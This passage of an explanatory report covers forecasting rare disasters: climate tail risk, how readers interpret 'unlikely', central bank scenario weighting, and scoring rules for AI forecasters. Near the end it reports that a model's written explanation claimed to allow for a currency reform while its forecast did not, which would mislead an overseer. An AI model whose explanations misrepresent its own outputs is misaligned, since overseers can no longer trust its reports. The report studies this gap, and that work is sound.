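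Sutton illustrated the argument with damage that grows exponentially. If damage doubles with each degree of sensitivity, about 23 per cent of the expected damage in the example lies above 5 °C, provided the calculation stops at a sensible limit such as 20 °C. Without a limit, the expected damage is infinite, because the lognormal distribution has no upper bound and damage eventually grows faster than probability shrinks. In this case the infinity is easy to dismiss, because the sum only starts growing again at sensitivities above about 130 °C, which are physically absurd.

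The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the problem can be much harder to dismiss. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" concerns the amount that people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. Let C be future consumption relative to today's. A common assumption in economics is that an extra unit is worth C^(−η), where η is a positive number that measures aversion to risk. An extra unit is therefore worth far more to a ruined society than to a rich one. Writing Y for ln C and ignoring ordinary discounting, the value of the guarantee is

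E[ C^(−η) ] = E[ e^(−ηY) ]

If Y is normally distributed with a known mean m and standard deviation s, this equals exp(−ηm + η²s²/2), which is finite. But nobody knows s, and people have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. If their prior beliefs leave enough room for very large values of s, the predictive distribution of Y becomes a Student-t distribution. The probability density of a large fall in consumption, Y = −y, then shrinks only like a power of y, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. The expected value contains the integral

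∫ e^(ηy) y^(−ν−1) dy

where ν increases with the amount of data. This integral is infinite for every finite ν. More data makes the tail thinner, but never thin enough, and on these assumptions no sacrifice today would be too large.

The theorem requires a *fat* tail, which here means one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential. It also requires that consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero, and that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as this happens. Critics have challenged each of these conditions.

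William Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, argued that the result holds only in special circumstances. Robert Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, argued that it makes little sense to place unlimited value on one extra unit of consumption. If that value has an upper limit, the expectation is finite however fat the tail is, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Setting a minimum level of consumption has the same effect. If η is 2 and consumption can never fall below 1 per cent of today's level, the expected value of an extra unit cannot exceed 10,000 times its value today. Treating tiny probabilities as zero would also make the expectation finite.

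These replies refute the claim that society should pay any price, but the answer can still depend heavily on the chosen limit. Lowering the consumption floor from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the maximum from 10,000 to 1 million. The climate example also depends heavily on the limit if its upper tail is fatter. Suppose the chance that the sensitivity exceeds 5 °C stays at 5 per cent, but each doubling of the threshold above that divides the chance of exceeding it by only eight. If damage doubles with each degree, raising the cut-off from 10 to 20 °C multiplies the expected damage by about 17. The same change makes almost no difference with the original lognormal tail.

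An expected damage figure can therefore be finite and still depend mainly on an assumption about the far tail. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* reports that Weitzman took a similar view in 2011. He thought that tail risks would dominate any cost-benefit analysis, and that scientists could measure them only once it was too late to avoid the consequences.

### Starting from the outcome to avoid

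Most climate projections start from a date and a probability and report how large the change is likely to be. In *Telling the boiling frog what he needs to know*, Sharpe (2019) proposed starting instead with an outcome that people want to avoid and reporting how its probability changes over time.

The proverbial frog in slowly heating water may see no reason to jump if an adviser says the water will be about 2 °C warmer in five minutes. It would probably react differently if told it had a 1 per cent chance of boiling to death within five minutes, rising to 100 per cent within 20.

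The argument behind the image is that a risk has a probability, an impact and a time, but a chart with two axes can show only two of these in full and must hold the third fixed. Any fixed date, such as 2100, is arbitrary and leaves out whatever comes later. Any fixed probability is also arbitrary, and a chart of the most likely warming leaves out worse outcomes. But some impacts are natural choices for the fixed value. Safety rules already set maximum probabilities for the collapse of a building, the insolvency of an insurer and the death of a worker.

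Sharpe's climate example uses an estimate that warming of about 7 °C would make parts of the world too hot and humid for the human body to tolerate. On a very high emissions pathway, the probability of passing 7 °C is low throughout this century, then rises quickly to above 50%. A chart that ends in 2100 would make this risk look negligible.

Sharpe then counted the charts in IPCC reports. In the fifth assessment's volume on impacts, about 26 figures showed impact over time and only four showed probability over time. In the 2018 special report on 1.5 °C of warming, four of the 17 relevant figures showed probability over time, but only one clearly used a physically meaningful threshold.

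Sharpe wants a series of exceedance probabilities, to use the term from the flood example. Like ERCOT's alert probabilities, these do not show how far a threshold might be exceeded. This matters less if the threshold marks a worst case, such as the frog's death, but Sharpe acknowledges that the climate has no single threshold of this kind. Many thresholds are also local or need expert judgement, and some probabilities cannot be quantified. Sharpe thought the greatest obstacle was that someone must first decide what to avoid, and policymakers may not know enough to do so.

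The probability also depends on future emissions. Allan and colleagues report separate ranges for five emissions pathways and do not assess how likely each pathway is. Their very likely range for warming by the end of the century is 2.1 to 3.5 °C on the intermediate pathway and 3.3 to 5.7 °C on the highest. Readers cannot work out the overall chance of passing 4 °C from these ranges.

The sixth assessment adopted part of Sharpe's approach for sea level. Alongside the usual projections for given dates, it showed when the sea might reach a given height, which is often more useful to someone designing a sea wall.

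### How readers interpret "unlikely"

Readers may discount even a well-chosen threshold if the word used with it suggests that the event will not happen. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) tested this in eight experiments with 4,150 UK participants. They compared negative phrases, such as "it is unlikely", with positive ones for similar probabilities, such as "there is a small probability".

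On average, the 301 participants in the first experiment took each of the four phrases tested to mean a probability between 15 and 19 per cent. They also chose an ending for a sentence about a possible flood. After "it is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because", 91 per cent chose a reason against a flood, such as the distance from the river, compared with only 21 per cent after "there is a small possibility".

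Participants then imagined a scientist making a statement about 3 °C of warming in a television discussion. When the scientist called such warming "unlikely", 53 per cent thought the scientist disagreed with the other scientists present, compared with 22 per cent when the scientist said there was "a small possibility" of it.

A second experiment showed 481 participants the sea-level rises projected by 200 models, which ranged from 50 to 90 centimetres. Asked to name a rise that was "unlikely", 60 per cent chose a value that no model had produced, compared with 11 per cent for "a small possibility". Misreading the chart does not explain this, because people who answered every question about it correctly chose such values just as often. Many readers apparently take "unlikely" to describe something outside the forecast, so they would misunderstand a forecaster who uses it for the tail.

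In the fifth experiment, 802 people each read one of four statements attributed to the IPCC:

| Statement about warming of 3 °C | Scientists thought to agree, out of 100 | Readers who thought it drew attention to 3 °C happening | Concern, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely to reach 3 °C | 42 | 34 per cent | 2.64 |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75 per cent | 2.66 |
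| There is a 10–33 per cent probability that it will | 62 | 79 per cent | 2.80 |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39 per cent | 2.70 |

The positive phrase and the numerical range both did better than "unlikely". Rewording the sentence to say what is likely did not help, although IPCC authors strongly prefer that form. Juanchich and colleagues found that the sixth assessment used "likely" 26 times as often as "unlikely".

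The wording also changed how much evidence people thought a forecast had behind it. In a test with newspaper headlines, people thought a forecast of 2 °C of warming in Australia was better supported when the headline used "a small possibility" than when it used "unlikely". For a forecast of less rain in Africa, the difference in perceived evidence was not statistically significant, and the difference in perceived consensus was small.

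Readers' expectations may explain part of the effect. Someone who expects strong warming may think that few scientists would agree that it is "unlikely", because the statement seems wrong. The sixth experiment, with 873 people, fits this explanation. The wording had a clear effect on perceived consensus when the forecast warming was lower than people expected, but little or none when it was higher.

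There is strong evidence that wording directs attention, but weaker evidence that it changes what people do. In the fifth experiment, participants reported about the same level of concern for all four statements. However, Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability". The researchers have not yet tested climate scientists or policymakers, who may be more used to the IPCC's vocabulary.

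### Storylines for severe outcomes

The sixth assessment partly did what Sutton had asked for. The IPCC listed *low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes* and *physical climate storylines* among its key new topics. A storyline is a self-consistent account of how the climate could unfold, usually without a probability. The IPCC used storylines to describe worlds in which climate sensitivity is above the very likely range or the polar ice sheets melt unusually fast.

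The summary for policymakers has a section on such outcomes, and it treats the AMOC in a format close to Sutton's. Allan and colleagues first state medium confidence that these ocean currents will not collapse abruptly before 2100. They then describe the very likely effects of a collapse, including weaker African and Asian monsoons and a drier Europe.

To map high warming, the IPCC started from its highest emissions pathway. Under that pathway, its best estimate is that the world will be 3.5 °C warmer in 2081–2100 than in 1995–2014, and the top of the very likely range is 4.8 °C. The IPCC mapped the average of five climate models with warming close to that upper limit. It separately mapped the average of five models that exceeded the limit, so readers can see the pattern of warming outside the range.

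The IPCC treated sea level most fully, placing projections that include poorly understood ice-sheet processes next to its main projections in both the full report and the summary. 10 New Insights in Climate Science, an annual review of research, notes that the IPCC did not rule out a rise of 2 metres by 2100 or 5 metres by 2150. It also warns that the label "low-likelihood" can mislead, because the probability of some of these outcomes is poorly known and might not be low. The experiments on wording suggest another problem with the label, since 86 per cent of participants responded to "the likelihood is low" with a reason why the flood would not happen.

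Governments have since given the subject more space, approving an outline in 2025 for the seventh assessment that includes a chapter on abrupt changes, tipping points and low-likelihood, high-impact events.

One objection to highlighting such outcomes is that it is scaremongering. Sutton suspected that earlier reports had concentrated on the likely range partly because they feared this charge, and replied that policymakers need to know about severe possibilities. The experiments offer modest support for highlighting these outcomes, since "a small probability" drew far more attention to 3 °C of warming than "unlikely" did without making readers more worried. But they tested single sentences, and a detailed storyline about failing monsoons could worry readers more.

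Another objection is false precision. Critics cited in *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* say the panel has relied too much on numerical probabilities that the evidence does not support. Sutton tried to avoid this by placing every severe scenario in the single broad category "very unlikely" (0 to 10 per cent).

But a broad category can be too vague for some decisions. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* gives the example of flood managers, who would act very differently if an extreme downpour had a 1 per cent chance than if it had a 5 per cent chance, although "extremely unlikely" covers both. Storylines with no probability have the same drawback as ERCOT's early scenarios, because a reader cannot tell how much weight to give them.

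Planners can still use such a storyline to test a plan. For example, if a coastal defence might fail once the sea has risen by 1 metre, the storyline shows how early that could happen, and planners can check whether they would have time to build something higher. Planners in the Netherlands and New Zealand already use a related method, in which they prepare several sequences of measures and switch between them as conditions change. They can do this without an exact probability of rapid ice loss, as long as the forecaster includes the possibility.

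## Central bank scenarios and a component for what they leave out

Central banks set interest rates partly on forecasts of growth and inflation. They usually present the uncertainty in these forecasts either as a probability band around a single forecast or as a few named alternative scenarios, such as a credit crunch or a jump in energy prices. A band doesn't show how bad things could get beyond its edges. Scenarios usually come without probabilities, and they leave out any outcome that the forecasters didn't choose to include.

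### The white space around a fan chart

In 1993 the Bank of England began publishing its inflation forecast with a shaded area around it. The area extended above and below the forecast by the Bank's average past error, so inflation should have landed inside it only slightly more than half the time. But Britton, Fisher and Whitley reported in *The Inflation Report projections* (1998) that readers often mistook the area's edges for upper and lower limits.

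In February 1996 the Bank switched to the *fan chart*, which shows the predictive distribution as bands of colour that get lighter further from the centre. The bands cover 90 per cent of the probability. The other 10 per cent, which includes the most extreme outcomes, falls in the white space around the fan.

The Bank did have a distribution for the white space, but a formula determined its shape. The committee that sets interest rates chose a central forecast, a degree of uncertainty and a balance between upside and downside risks. The formula turned these choices into a bell curve that could be wider on one side than the other, but each side was still half of a normal curve, with a thin tail.

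Suppose the outer edges of a fan chart mark a 90 per cent band for economic growth, running from 0 to 4 per cent. If the distribution is normal, the chance of growth below −3 per cent is about 1 in 50,000. A heavy-tailed Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom can have the same band but gives a chance of about 1 in 200.

The Bank draws a separate fan chart for each variable, so a reader of the growth and inflation charts cannot tell how likely a recession and high inflation are to occur together. Britton and colleagues note that a surge in demand usually pushes growth and inflation up together, while a sudden rise in oil prices pushes them in opposite directions.

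### Bernanke's case for scenarios

In 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. The review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, published in April 2024, explains that staff set the width of the bands using the Bank's forecast errors since 2004 but gave the errors of 2020 less weight. This keeps one unusual year from dominating every later forecast, but it also means the bands reflect the pandemic less than the full record would. ERCOT made a similar choice when it excluded the February 2021 storm from its outage data.

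Bernanke recommended eliminating the fan charts, because they had "weak conceptual foundations" and the public paid them little attention. He recommended that the Bank instead publish selected alternative scenarios next to its central forecast. He suggested starting with one or two scenarios about risks, plus a few about interest rates and the committee's own assumptions, and warned that too many could confuse the public. The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of the review's recommendations.

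Several economists objected in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses that Aikman and Barwell edited in 2024. Charles Goodhart of the London School of Economics pointed out that the number of possible scenarios is huge and called the choice among them "even more ad hoc than the fan chart". David Aikman of King's Business School asked how anyone could hold the committee to account for its scenarios. With a fan chart, observers can at least check over many years whether outcomes fall inside each band as often as they should. That is an advantage, but the check mostly tests the bulk of the distribution. In 100 independent forecasts, about ten outcomes should fall in the white space outside the bands, and the check does not test how far out they fall.

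The Bank began publishing scenarios in November 2025. In April 2026, during an energy shock from the Middle East, it replaced its central forecast with three scenarios, according to *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026). In *Central reservations*, a June 2026 speech, Taylor compared this change to the London Underground's announcement that "the Central line is partially suspended". The Bank of Canada had already published two scenarios without probabilities in 2025, because US trade policy was so unpredictable.

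Adrian and colleagues describe scenarios and distributions as complementary, because only scenarios explain what might happen and only distributions show how likely it is. They add that scenarios for setting interest rates typically cover large risks but not extreme ones. In December 2007, the Federal Reserve's staff expected growth of 1.3 per cent in the coming year. The recession that followed was far deeper than their worst domestic scenario, a credit crunch in which the economy shrank by 0.4 per cent.

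### Matching scenarios to a reference distribution

Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Concordance for Parameter Optimisation and Mixture Synthesis*, propose a way to connect the two forms. They took the Federal Reserve staff's December 2020 forecast for growth in 2021, which consisted of a baseline and five alternatives. (The Federal Reserve releases these forecasts after five years.) They turned each of the six into a nearly normal distribution, then added a *backstop*, a deliberately wide distribution not based on any scenario, to cover outcomes that were improbable under the other six.

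The combined forecast is a weighted average of the seven distributions:

f(y) = α₀p₀(y) + α₁p₁(y) + … + α₆p₆(y)

where y is growth, p₀ is the baseline, p₆ is the backstop, and the weights α add up to one. The aim is to choose weights that bring f as close as possible to a *reference distribution* p, a separate statistical forecast of the same quantity. Here the reference came from Outlook-at-Risk, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimates quantiles of growth one year ahead.

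To measure closeness, imagine that a coin toss decides whether someone draws a growth figure from f or from p. A judge who knows both distributions sees the figure and works out the probability that it came from the wrong one. The average of this probability is the *expected misclassification rate*:

π = ∫ f(y) p(y) / [ f(y) + p(y) ] dy

π reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the two distributions are identical and the judge can only guess. The best weights maximize π.

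| Component | Best match, per cent | Best match if no scenario may outweigh the baseline, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8 | 45.2 |
| Second round of severe restrictions | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Early vaccine | 0 | 0.6 |
| Additional fiscal support | 0 | 0.6 |
| Inflationary pressures | 92.6 | 45.2 |
| Lower inflation expectations | 0 | 1.5 |
| Backstop | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Misclassification rate | 0.497 | 0.490 |

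The right-hand column also includes a small penalty that keeps every weight above zero. Without it, a tiny change in the inputs can switch the weight of one of two similar scenarios between zero and a positive value.

### What a weight of 5.6 per cent means

"Inflationary pressures" received a weight of 92.6 per cent because its distribution for growth resembled the reference more than the others did, not because it had a 92.6 per cent chance of happening. Adrian and colleagues show that the weights are true probabilities only if one model produced all the distributions and exactly one of the scenarios must occur. The named scenarios were somewhat too narrow for the reference, so adding a little of the wide backstop component improved the match. The backstop's 5.6 per cent weight reflects that improvement rather than the chance of an unforeseen event.

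The backstop is still useful because it can keep an outcome in the summary, with a probability, when no named scenario covers it. Suppose the backstop gives a severe slump a 20 per cent chance and the named scenarios give it none. If the backstop has a weight of 5.6 per cent, the combined forecast puts the chance at 0.056 × 0.2, or about 1.1 per cent. An AI adviser could keep a similar residual category.

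But a high misclassification rate does not guarantee that a summary includes the rare outcomes. If the river town's forecaster drops the 1 per cent of seasons that are disasters and keeps only the ordinary season, π is 0.99/1.99, or 0.4975. This is as good as the best match for December 2020, and π would be the same whether a disaster cost 500 million or 5 billion dollars.

Adrian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives relatively little weight to the tails, but consider this a strength because it makes the results more stable. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Brenner and Amin used to limit pessimism, is much more sensitive to the tails. For the town it would be infinite, because the shortened forecast gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under the reference. With heavy-tailed references it can be infinite even when the two distributions look alike, which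 makes it hard to use for choosing weights.

In the December 2020 test, minimising this divergence gave the backstop a weight of 6.0 per cent, almost the same as before. Minimising the total variation distance, which is half the area between the two curves, gave it only 0.3 per cent. The scenarios and the reference were the same in each case, so anyone who treats the backstop's weight as a warning should know which measure produced it.

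None of the combinations reproduced the reference's heavy tails. The reference had just under three degrees of freedom, while all seven components, including the backstop, had 50, which made them close to normal. Widening a thin-tailed distribution makes moderately bad outcomes more probable, but its tail still shrinks much faster than the reference's.

### Larger gaps before the financial crisis

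The backstop received far more weight in an earlier test. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2025) compared the staff scenarios of December 2007 with those of December 2018, a calm period. It built each backstop from the alternatives already on the list, giving it the median of their medians, the lowest of their 15 per cent quantiles and the highest of their 85 per cent quantiles.

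For 2007 the backstop received 31 per cent of the weight, or 27 per cent with a small penalty on zero weights. For 2018 it received 7 or 8 per cent. The researchers call a large weight a "red flag" that the scenarios leave out risks. The rule that no component could outweigh the baseline may have kept the 2007 weight too low, since the backstop's weight exactly equalled the baseline's.

The backstop also depends on which scenarios the staff think of. In 2007 they took its 15 per cent quantile, growth of −1.0 per cent, from the credit crunch scenario. If they had not thought of a credit crunch, the backstop would have been narrower and so a weaker safeguard.

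### Scenarios that inherit thin tails

The Federal Reserve's staff usually publish only a single path for each alternative scenario, so the researchers had to supply the distributions themselves. In the 2025 paper they used *entropic tilting*, which changes the baseline's probabilities as little as possible while moving its median to the scenario's figure, m. If F₀(m) is the baseline's probability of growth at or below m, the new distribution is

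p₀(y) × 0.5 / F₀(m) for growth up to m

p₀(y) × 0.5 / [1 − F₀(m)] for growth above m

Half the probability now lies on each side of m, but the distribution within each half still has the baseline's shape. If the baseline has a thin lower tail, the crisis scenario does too.

The "financial-based recession" scenario of December 2018 shows how badly this can turn out. After tilting, median growth was −0.6 per cent and the 15 per cent quantile was −1.0 per cent, so a severe recession was unlikely under the scenario. Yet there was a 15 per cent chance of growth above 3.1 per cent. A standard check gave warning of the problem, showing that the tilted sample carried only as much information as 0.6 per cent of the original one, because so few of the baseline's outcomes resembled a recession.

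In their 2026 papers, the researchers instead moved the whole baseline curve to the scenario's figure, and in one paper they also widened it slightly. This removes the odd boom in the middle of a recession, but the tails stay thin. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* therefore recommends that staff produce a full distribution for every scenario, using a model suited to it. A financial crisis can feed on itself, as falling asset prices force banks to sell more assets and cut lending. Adjusting a model's baseline cannot add these spirals if the model lacks them. Adrian and colleagues point out that they are missing from the Federal Reserve's main model, which the staff used for all the domestic scenarios of 2007.

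Following this advice would take much more work. Some Bank of England staff told Bernanke that even ordinary scenarios could take time away from the central forecast. But central banks could limit the work to the few scenarios in which a crisis might reinforce itself, since the baseline's model can handle something like a mild slowdown abroad.

### When the reference is wrong

The method's results depend heavily on the reference distribution. For December 2018, replacing the New York estimates with the Federal Reserve Board's own risk estimates cut the backstop's weight from 7 or 8 per cent to between 0 and 1 per cent. The Board's distribution had thinner tails and lay close to the baseline, so the backstop had almost nothing to add.

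The results for 2007 are also weakened by hindsight, because the New York Fed calculated its Outlook-at-Risk figures for that year long afterwards. In *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, Adrian and colleagues left out the backstop and avoided this problem by using two forecasts made at the time. One came from the New York Fed's staff, who watched financial markets closely and gave negative growth a 25 per cent chance. The other was a survey of professional forecasters, who gave it 7 per cent.

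With the New York staff's forecast as the reference, the credit crunch scenario received 24 per cent of the weight, and the method showed that the scenarios were not severe enough. With the survey as the reference, the credit crunch scenario received 1 per cent and the largest gap was on the optimistic side, so the method would have encouraged the staff to add a more optimistic scenario in the month the recession began.

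Adrian and colleagues recommend calculating the weights for every reference that policymakers take seriously and reporting the spread. For 2007, this would have shown the disagreement clearly, but it does not help if all the references miss the same danger. Outlook-at-Risk publishes quantiles only from 10 to 90 per cent, and the researchers extended them with a fitted curve. The heavy tails in their reference are therefore an extrapolation, and the published figures do not directly show how likely a 1-in-100 slump is.

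### Finding the missing event

Even with a good reference, a large backstop weight does not show which event the scenarios leave out. A slump of 3 per cent could come from bank failures, a pandemic or a war, and each calls for different preparations. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* likewise notes that a backstop has no clear economic meaning and is hard to communicate. It suggests finding where the combined forecast falls short of the reference, writing a new scenario for that region and recalculating the weights. Staff can also work backwards from a bad outcome to the events that could cause it. Banks call this *reverse stress testing*, and it resembles Sharpe's proposal for climate risks.

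This search covers only the quantities in the reference. One December 2018 scenario, "Supply constraints", had the same growth as the baseline but higher inflation, so the researchers dropped it when they looked at growth alone. When they added inflation, it received a weight of only 0.6 per cent, because the reference leaned towards lower inflation than the baseline. Inflation surged in 2021 and 2022, but that was well beyond the forecast's one-year horizon, so the surge doesn't show that the low weight was wrong. Still, if the staff had used such weights to choose which scenarios to keep, they might have discarded one whose mechanism later became central to the outlook.

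## AI forecasters and the scores that overlook their tails

Central banks can compare scenarios with a reference distribution, but the final test of a forecast is the actual outcome. Researchers test AI forecasters this way, using formulas that score each forecast against its outcome. Some of these formulas barely penalise a forecaster for leaving out a rare disaster. This matters because buyers may choose AI systems by their scores, and developers may train them to score higher.

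### What three common scores penalise

A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is *proper* if honest reporting gives the best expected score. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists the Brier score and the log score as common choices for yes-or-no events, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for quantities. All three are proper, and as defined here, lower scores are better.

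The *Brier score* of a forecast f is (f − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

The term q(1 − q) is the same for every forecaster, and (f − q)² is the penalty for reporting f instead of q.

Suppose a disaster has a probability of 0.001. A forecaster who reports 0 instead adds 0.000001 to their expected Brier score, where lower is better. Exaggerating the risk tenfold, to 0.01, adds 81 times as much. A small error on an ordinary question, such as reporting 0.51 for a fair coin, adds 100 times as much. A developer who wants a better average Brier score therefore gains almost nothing by making a model take such disasters into account.

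The *log score* is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the disaster happens after a forecast of 0, the score is infinite. Since the disaster has some chance of happening, the expected penalty for reporting 0 is infinite too.

One such miss would outweigh every other forecast in a test, so a test designer may raise very low forecasts to some minimum before scoring them. With a minimum of 1 in 10,000, the expected penalty for reporting 0 shrinks to about 0.0014 (using natural logarithms). *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a family of proper rules for very small probabilities. It deals with the chance that a language model, the kind of text-trained program behind chatbots, produces a specific harmful output. That chance may be anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and forecasts at those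 two extremes get almost the same Brier score.

Even a proper scoring rule rewards honesty only on average. If a test covers 500 independent possible disasters, each with probability 0.001, there is a 61 per cent chance that none occurs. In that case, a forecaster who reported 0 every time would beat one who reported 0.001 under both the Brier and the log score.

The CRPS grades a whole predictive distribution. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and y is the actual outcome, then

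CRPS = ∫ ( F(z) − 1{z ≥ y} )² dz

The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold z. If the true distribution is G, the extra penalty expected for reporting F instead of G is ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz, which grows as F gets further from G.

For the river town, an honest forecast has an expected CRPS of 4.94 million dollars. A forecaster who leaves out the 1 per cent chance of a 500 million dollar flood scores 4.99 million, which is only 1 per cent worse. If the flood cost 5 billion, the scores would be about 49.5 and 50.0 million, again a difference of 1 per cent. The CRPS depends on how severe a disaster is, but it squares the missing probability, so leaving out a small probability worsens the score much less than putting a lot of probability in the wrong place.

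According to *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), most earlier tests of AI forecasters used a single measure, such as the Brier score or the share of correct answers. The paper's own test adds betting returns and calibration (whether events given a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time). But its questions, taken from prediction markets, are also yes-or-no, so it cannot show how a model would forecast the size of a loss.

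### Stronger models and worse long-range forecasts

In May 2026, Merrill, Lee and Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Is Capability a Liability?* that the choice of score can reverse the ranking of AI forecasters. They tested 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and compared the models' forecasting scores with their ranking on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The rank correlation between the two is +1 if more capable models always forecast better and −1 if they always forecast worse.

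One test used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations grow, trade and fight. The researchers let the computer play, paused each game at turn 60 and gave the language models a written report on it. The models forecast six quantities, such as the money in a civilisation's treasury, up to 210 turns ahead. Each forecast consisted of five quantiles, at 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90 per cent.

Under the CRPS, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.67 at 30 turns ahead but −0.42 at 210. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, scored with the Brier score, it was +0.45. To check whether the type of question caused the difference, the researchers converted the quantile forecasts into probabilities of exceeding a threshold. For the four quantities that often declined during a game, the same forecasts gave a correlation of +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 under the CRPS.

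Merrill and colleagues suspected that the problem arises when something grows faster and faster and then reverses. They simulated 50 epidemics in which infections rose exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission. The models saw only the first 60 days, as a list of unlabelled numbers. For comparison, the researchers made series that grew in a straight line and then dropped in the same way. They also tried several sets of historical data:

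| Data | Forecast horizon | Correlation under the CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy game | 210 turns | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | Up to 210 days | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a crash | Up to 210 steps | +0.61 |
| US measles, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| US measles, 1928–1962 | 16 weeks | −0.42 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | Up to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities | 36 months | −0.67 |
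| Hyperinflation, 12 episodes | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |

The researchers picked the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they knew growth had reversed, so these results do not show how often the problem would occur in practice. The measles data are a fairer test because they include all 1,339 usable state seasons before the vaccine. The ranking did not reverse for influenza, which the researchers attribute to its less explosive growth.

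With fewer than 30 models, the correlations are imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for the game result runs from −0.72 to −0.02, and leaving out three models from the company Mistral halves the measles correlation to −0.20. But the effect does not depend only on differences between companies, since the correlation for the decline-prone quantities in the game was −0.80 among OpenAI's ten models.

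### An upper tail in the wrong place

To find the part of the forecast that caused the trouble, Merrill and colleagues scored each quantile separately with the *pinball loss*. For a 90 per cent quantile q and an outcome y, this is

0.9 × (y − q) if y is at least q

0.1 × (q − y) if y is below q

For the 90th percentile, the pinball loss penalises a forecast that is too low nine times as much per unit as one that is too high, so the best forecast is the value that the outcome exceeds 10 per cent of the time. The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all quantiles.

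The correlation between capability and accuracy at the 90 per cent quantile fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest for the decline-prone quantities in the game, and from +0.63 at 2 weeks to −0.44 at 16 weeks for measles. The correlation at the 10 per cent quantile changed much less. Stronger models detected the growth and extended it further, which raised their upper quantiles. When growth reversed, those quantiles were far above the outcome.

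On average, the models' upper quantiles were too low. At the longest horizon in the game, only 61 per cent of outcomes fell below the models' 90 per cent quantiles, and for measles at 16 weeks only 21 per cent did. Stronger models came closer to 90 per cent in both cases.

A model can come closer to having 90 per cent of outcomes fall below its 90 per cent quantile and still score worse. Suppose ten outbreaks look alike at first, but five end with 100 cases a week and five with 300. A cautious model gives 200 as its 90 per cent quantile for each. Half the outcomes fall below that, and the average pinball loss is 50. A model that assumes the growth will continue gives 5,000. All the outcomes fall below that, which is closer to 90 per cent, but the average loss is 480.

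Merrill and colleagues attribute the poor scores to high upper quantiles, which help in the few severe cases and hurt in the many ordinary ones. This explanation doesn't fit the measles figures well, though it could be true of the game. If 79 per cent of outcomes were above the 90 per cent quantile, the overshoots were a minority and must have been enormous to dominate the average. Some clearly were, since three models with higher capability ratings had average errors above 100,000 cases, while the three Mistral models had average errors of about 400. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from a few absurdly high forecasts.

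The stronger models allowed for extreme growth but gave too little weight to a reversal, even when they could describe one. Whether this error hides a disaster depends on which direction is harmful. In an epidemic, an upper tail that is too high exaggerates the danger, and a health ministry might waste money on hospital beds. In a housing bubble, the disaster is the fall in prices, so the lower quantiles need to leave room for it. The game's results suggest that they may not. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), which described the game test in June 2026, reports that at the two longest horizons about half of the treasuries ended below the stated 10 per cent quantile.

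Merrill and colleagues recommend testing AI forecasters with the CRPS, the log score, or Brier scores at several high thresholds. Their own results raise doubts about the Brier scores. They calculated these for measles at nine thresholds, and stronger models did better at every one, but 10 per cent of outcomes exceeded even the highest threshold. Brier scores at these thresholds are the same whether a forecast overshoots slightly or by a factor of 100. The CRPS does reveal such large overshoots, but as the town's floods show, it would barely change if a forecast left out a 1-in-100 disaster.

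### What the models knew about reversals

The models might have extended the growth only because their input did not identify what the numbers measured. Merrill and colleagues tested this by naming the subject. For COVID-19, giving the country and the starting date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. For house prices, naming the city and the price index raised it by 0.86, making it positive. The correlation rose by 0.36 for measles and 0.24 for the simulated epidemics, but did not change for hyperinflation.

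The COVID-19 improvement may come partly from memory, because a model trained after 2020 has probably read how the pandemic went in each country and could have recalled it from the name and date. For measles, the researchers tried a vaguer hint, one sentence saying that the series showed a communicable disease. This changed the correlation from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks, but only from −0.49 to −0.39 at 12 weeks. A general reminder that the trend might not continue made no difference for COVID-19 and little for hyperinflation.

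The researchers asked four models what was happening to the economy in each of the 12 episodes, and 46 of the 48 answers correctly identified the inflationary crisis, so ignorance does not explain the hyperinflation result. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, it wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform), adding downside uncertainty". Its forecast still followed the trend, and the median was about seven million times too high. An overseer who read only the explanation would have thought that the forecast allowed for a currency reform.

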